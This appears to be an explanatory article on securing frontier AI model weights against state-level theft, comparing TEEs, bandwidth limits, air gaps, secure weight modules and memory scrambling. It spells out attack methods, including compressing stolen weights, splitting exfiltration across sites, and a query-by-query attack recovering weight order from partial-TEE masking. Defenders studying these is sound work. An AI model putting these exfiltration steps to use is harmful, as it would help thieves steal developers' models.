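The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone from the highest level must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. These employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, undergo interviews, and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

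They go through full screening again every 13 months, less often than RAND's checks every six months at SL3, although the draft adds intensive monitoring in between. A private company also can't search all the records that a government can, and the authors doubt that private vetting is enough against this attacker.

At SL5, a TEE is one part of a protected site and can't substitute for the site itself. Much of the commercial appeal of confidential computing is that a developer can put its model in a building it doesn't control, but the draft doesn't allow this. Even with perfect accelerators, an ordinary cloud data centre would not qualify without the walls, the vetted staff and the physical limit on outgoing data.

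A cloud company could build a site that met all these requirements. But the developer's chief security officer or site security manager would certify it, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A developer in a hurry to use a new model would have a reason to approve its own site.

### Will the chips exist in time?

The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by 2028 or 2029. Security features take years to develop, and a developer can't add them once the design is finished. The ITX prototype, for example, went to the factory in 2020, and three years later Vaswani and colleagues still wrote that "significant work remains" before production.

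Chip makers also need a reason to build these features. Tamper protection could make a chip more expensive and harder to repair, and most customers don't expect a state to attack their servers. Frontier developers buy enough chips to have some influence, especially if they ask together. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and OpenAI has begun to, so they could add the features without waiting for Nvidia.

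Government money might help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and the Task Force plans to suggest joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The government might also help vet staff, and it could give developers access to NSA-certified encryption devices for the lines between sites. The draft leaves open whether the commercial devices it specifies would be good enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state. If nobody can secure them, training one model across several sites might become impractical.

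The deadline may be too late even if developers meet it. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for a developer close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their current path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The first models that need this protection would then run on chips that don't provide it, so developers would have to rely more on the building, the staff and the limit on outgoing data.

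## How does it compare with other protections for weights?

Confidential computing stops a thief from reading the weights on the machine that runs them. Other controls limit how fast data can leave a building, cut the building off from outside networks, or move the weights into a purpose-built device. All these protections rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

| Control | What it assumes | How it fails |
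|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip keeps its keys secret and the approved code is safe | A thief extracts a key, exploits the loader or changes the KMS policy |
| Limit on outgoing data | The weights are much larger than anything the site needs to send | A thief compresses the weights, uses several routes or carries out a drive |
| Air-gapped network | Nobody carries the weights across the gap without permission | An insider does so, or misuses an approved transfer |
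| Secure weight module | Someone can build an accelerator that resists a state's laboratory | The design has a flaw, or a thief imitates the model from its answers |
| Scrambled accelerator memory | The host is trustworthy and the thief can't undo the scrambling | A thief takes over the host or solves the puzzle later |
| Part of the model in a TEE | The rest is useless without the part in the TEE | A thief works out the missing part from the data the TEE sends out |
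| Two-person approval | Nobody can subvert both people at once | One event compromises both |

### How long would the copying take?

A limit on outgoing bandwidth makes weights harder to steal because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit works even against a thief who has broken every other defence, provided the thief has to send the weights through the limited connection.

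The time needed to copy a model is

t = 8Nb ÷ r

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes that each one takes up, and r is the limit in bits per second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits. The table also shows how the time falls if the thief shrinks the weights or chooses a smaller model.

| Limit | A trillion weights, 8 bits each | The same model, 4 bits each | The same model, 1 bit each | 30 billion weights, 8 bits each |
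|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days | 2.8 days |

At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could copy the weights overnight. At 1 Mbit/s, he would have to stay undetected for three months while using the whole connection, which would crowd out legitimate traffic. If he used only a tenth of the bandwidth to avoid attention, copying would take two and a half years.

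#### How a thief can shorten it

Compression is the most serious problem. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but their methods have to let the chip unpack the weights quickly. A thief can spend days unpacking his copy after stealing it, and he can accept some loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that dropping the need for speed allows much smaller files, and that thefts that would once have taken months may be feasible in days. Cutting the time from 93 days to nine would take roughly tenfold compression, or less than one bit per weight for the model in the table.

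An attacker may also have several ways to get the weights out. If ten sites each hold the full model and each has a limit of 1 Mbit/s, he can copy a different tenth from each and finish in nine days. A limit on the main internet connection also doesn't stop him from sending the weights over a separate management network or carrying them out on a drive.

Limiting the rate of outbound data protects smaller models less because they have fewer bits to steal. A limit that is strict enough for a developer's largest model may allow a smaller one to be stolen over a weekend.

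The same paper on compression favours forensic watermarking, which hides a mark in the weights so that the developer can later show where a copy came from. This might deter a company that planned to sell the stolen model, but it is less likely to deter a state that ran the model in secret, because the state would never have to show it to anyone.

### Who uses such limits?

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* singles out bandwidth limits as the control most specific to protecting weights, since most of its other controls are good practice at any security-conscious company. In May 2025, Anthropic expected to tighten its first limits until a thief who had "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. That goal depends on detection as much as on the limit, because stretching the copying to 93 days helps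 only if the developer notices the strange traffic before the copying finishes.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave, the isolated network zone that holds the weights, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects an attempt to steal them. An intruder who takes over a router can change a limit set in its software but can't make a slow physical link carry more data. They don't set a specific limit, because it depends on the attacker and the size of the model.

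They also acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. To keep the outputs small, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers or combining results before sending them. An advanced model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

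### Why a public model can't be cut off

The draft places the Weight Enclaves inside a wider SL5 network that is also cut off from the outside, giving them a second barrier. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability take place inside an enclave, while staff and less sensitive systems on the wider network send it requests and approved code. Two enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection.

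If a developer has to move more data than the limit allows, its staff must carry it on encrypted drives. This planned exception is large enough for a whole model, and its security depends on who holds the drives and the key. The limit would also make it hard to train one model at several sites, which normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites exchanging their updates by drive once a day.

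None of this suits a public model, whose answers have to reach the internet. Suppose a service produces a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each. That is four terabytes of text, four times the size of the model in the table. If 100 data centres share the work equally, each sends 40 gigabytes a day, and a limit set at that level would let a thief take the model from one of them in 25 days. The real limit would have to be higher to allow for busy hours, images and audio.

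Text generally compresses better than weights, so a site that compresses its answers before sending them can set a lower limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes this idea further with a layered design. The most capable model sits behind a very strict limit and only answers short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which writes the full response. If each request needed only the 10 bits in the paper's title, a 1 Mbit/s link could handle 100,000 requests a second, compared with about 60 full answers of 500 tokens a second. Quality would probably suffer, especially on long tasks where the customer wants the stronger model's own wording or code.

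### A device built only for weights

RAND's SL5 calls for a specialised module to hold the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe a possible design, called a secure weight module, which the experts they consulted ranked eighth in importance among AI security projects. The module would store the weights and do all the calculations on them inside a tamper-resistant case. The rest of the data centre could send it a prompt and get an answer, but the module would have no command for reading the weights.

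A TEE shares its chip with other work and relies on dozens of components. Gekker and colleagues note that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could rearrange into a program for copying data. One part of its memory would hold the weights, which could be written only once, and a separate part would hold prompts, intermediate values and answers. The fixed circuits connecting the two parts would prevent weights from passing into the second. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

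The simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that the chip can't leak weights, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. But those contain fairly simple circuits, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that it would take 18 months to four years to develop resistance to tampering by states, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest a target of losing less than 10 percent of performance.

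The restrictions that make the module safer would also make it less useful. Researchers couldn't fine-tune weights that can be written only once, and a new kind of model might need a new chip. A frontier model would need many modules, so the links between them would have to be as secure as the modules.

Like a TEE, the module couldn't prevent distillation, which Gekker and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. They suggest noise and monitoring, as RAND does, as well as hiding the model's reasoning and returning only the most likely tokens instead of the full list of probabilities. All of these measures would work with a TEE too.

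### Can software do the job on ordinary hardware?

No secure weight module exists yet, and many accelerators in use have no TEE. Two kinds of software methods try to protect weights on hardware that the developer can't fully trust. One makes stolen data hard to interpret, and the other keeps a small but essential secret in a CPU's TEE.

#### Scrambling the memory

CloakLM, the memory-scrambling system by Jain and colleagues, is meant to stop a thief who can copy a GPU's memory or tap its connection to the CPU but doesn't control the host. It loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the pieces of each layer around the memory. It also fills the CPU-GPU connection with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

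Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. It reduced the share of a model's address ranges that corresponded to continuous stretches of physical memory from more than 90 percent to less than 3 percent. In about eight hours, they could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a raw copy of the memory, but not even 64 megabytes of a model protected by CloakLM. The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes, from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. CloakLM didn't measurably slow inference, though loading a model took about one second longer per gigabyte.

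The eight-hour test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a thief who has copied the memory has all the correct numbers and can spend months trying to put them in order. Jain and colleagues' attack tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer, and a better attack might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together. The delay is also short compared with the delay from limiting outgoing data. At 1 Mbit/s, sending out 48 gigabytes would take more than four days.

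Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is fair. CloakLM takes about 300 lines of code and needs no special hardware, so it is easy to add to a server without a TEE.

#### Keeping only part of the model in a TEE

A CPU's TEE is too slow to run a large language model by itself. Some schemes therefore leave most of the calculation to an ordinary GPU. The GPU gets weights in a shuffled order, and the TEE keeps the correct order secret. For some calculations, the two work together:

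1. The TEE adds random numbers, called a mask, to the model's intermediate values and shuffles them into the secret order.
2. The GPU multiplies the result by the shuffled weights.
3. The TEE subtracts the effect of the mask.

To find that effect, the TEE has to multiply the mask by the weights, which is the slow work the method is meant to avoid. A faster version prepares a small set of masks, such as ten, and calculates their effects in advance. It then mixes the masks in random proportions for each calculation.

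In February 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu) showed that this shortcut exposes the secret order of the weights. Every mask is a mixture of the same ten, so a thief who controls the host can learn to remove them all. He sends the TEE a list of zeros and gets back only a shuffled mask. After slightly more than ten of these, he can calculate a filter that cancels any mask the TEE produces. He then sends lists containing a single 1, each time in a different position, and sees where the 1 comes out. This reveals the secret order, so he can put the weights back in place.

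For a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights, recovering one layer's secret order took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes. At that pace, all 32 layers would take a few hours. One layer of a 405-billion-weight model took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8-billion-weight model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

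Saini and colleagues assumed that the TEE worked perfectly and attacked the masking method built around it. Using more masks slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Fresh masks would stop it, but they made the system 37 to 55 times slower, and in one test the first token took about three minutes. The attack was run on the researchers' own simulation of the faster version, which reuses masks. Some published schemes don't explicitly reuse masks, though they would probably need to in order to run a large model at a useful speed.

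A GPU with its own TEE avoids this problem because it can run the whole model inside the TEE, so a frontier developer with such GPUs has little reason to use a partial scheme. These schemes mainly appeal to companies that want to put models on phones, robots and other devices that lack such GPUs.

### Which controls fail together?

As with people who approve code, a second control adds little if the same mistake or the same person can defeat both.

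| Pair | Do they fail together? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TEE and bandwidth limit | Mostly not | A flaw in a chip doesn't raise the limit, but a stolen key can slip through it |
| TEE and two-person approval of the loader | Sometimes | One administrator who can edit the KMS policy gets around both |
| TEE and scrambled memory | Depends on the attack | Scrambling could hinder someone who probes the GPU's memory, but a thief inside the loader's virtual machine could defeat both |
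| Bandwidth limit and air gap | Often | Someone with a drive gets past both |
| TEE and secure weight module from one manufacturer | Often | A spy at the manufacturer could undermine both |
| Bandwidth limit and traffic monitoring | Only if the same people run both | An intruder with one login could raise a software limit and silence the alarm |

A TEE and a bandwidth limit work especially well together because each makes the other stronger. Properly encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress, so a thief who has taken over the host but not the TEE has to send the full 8 trillion bits, which takes 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. To shrink the weights, the thief would need them in plaintext and enough computing power inside the site to compress them. A TEE can also hide the contents of outgoing traffic from the developer's monitoring tools, but a bandwidth limit still works because it depends only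 on the number of bits sent.

Combining confidential computing with a bandwidth limit leaves one serious gap. The data key is so short that it can cross a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond. A thief who extracts the key from a TEE and downloads the encrypted weights from cloud storage can decrypt them despite the bandwidth limit at the inference site. The limit therefore also has to cover every place that stores the encrypted weights. It can't help on a customer's premises, where the customer already has the encrypted file.

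### Where to spend the next hour

The best use of extra effort depends on which copy of the weights is easiest to steal. If that copy is on a research cluster with a fast internet connection, strictly limiting how much data can leave the cluster is more worthwhile than improving the TEEs, and it needs no new accelerators. Researchers would have to move large results another way, and someone would have to check each exception to the limit.

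In a cloud partner's data centre, the partner usually runs the network. The partner could remove a limit on outgoing data or walk out with a drive, so the developer gains more from a TEE whose attestation it checks itself than from the limit. The limit still helps against an outside intruder.

A developer that already has both should probably fix the weaknesses they share before adding a third control. It can put the KMS policy and the bandwidth limit under different administrators, and move the encrypted weights behind the limit. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on also calls for regular exfiltration tests, so a red team could try to get a dummy file the size of the model out of the building. If the file gets out unnoticed, a better chip would not fix the problem.

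A developer can put off scrambling the memory unless it has to use GPUs without a TEE. But a developer that wants a secure weight module in several years has to begin work with a chip maker now.
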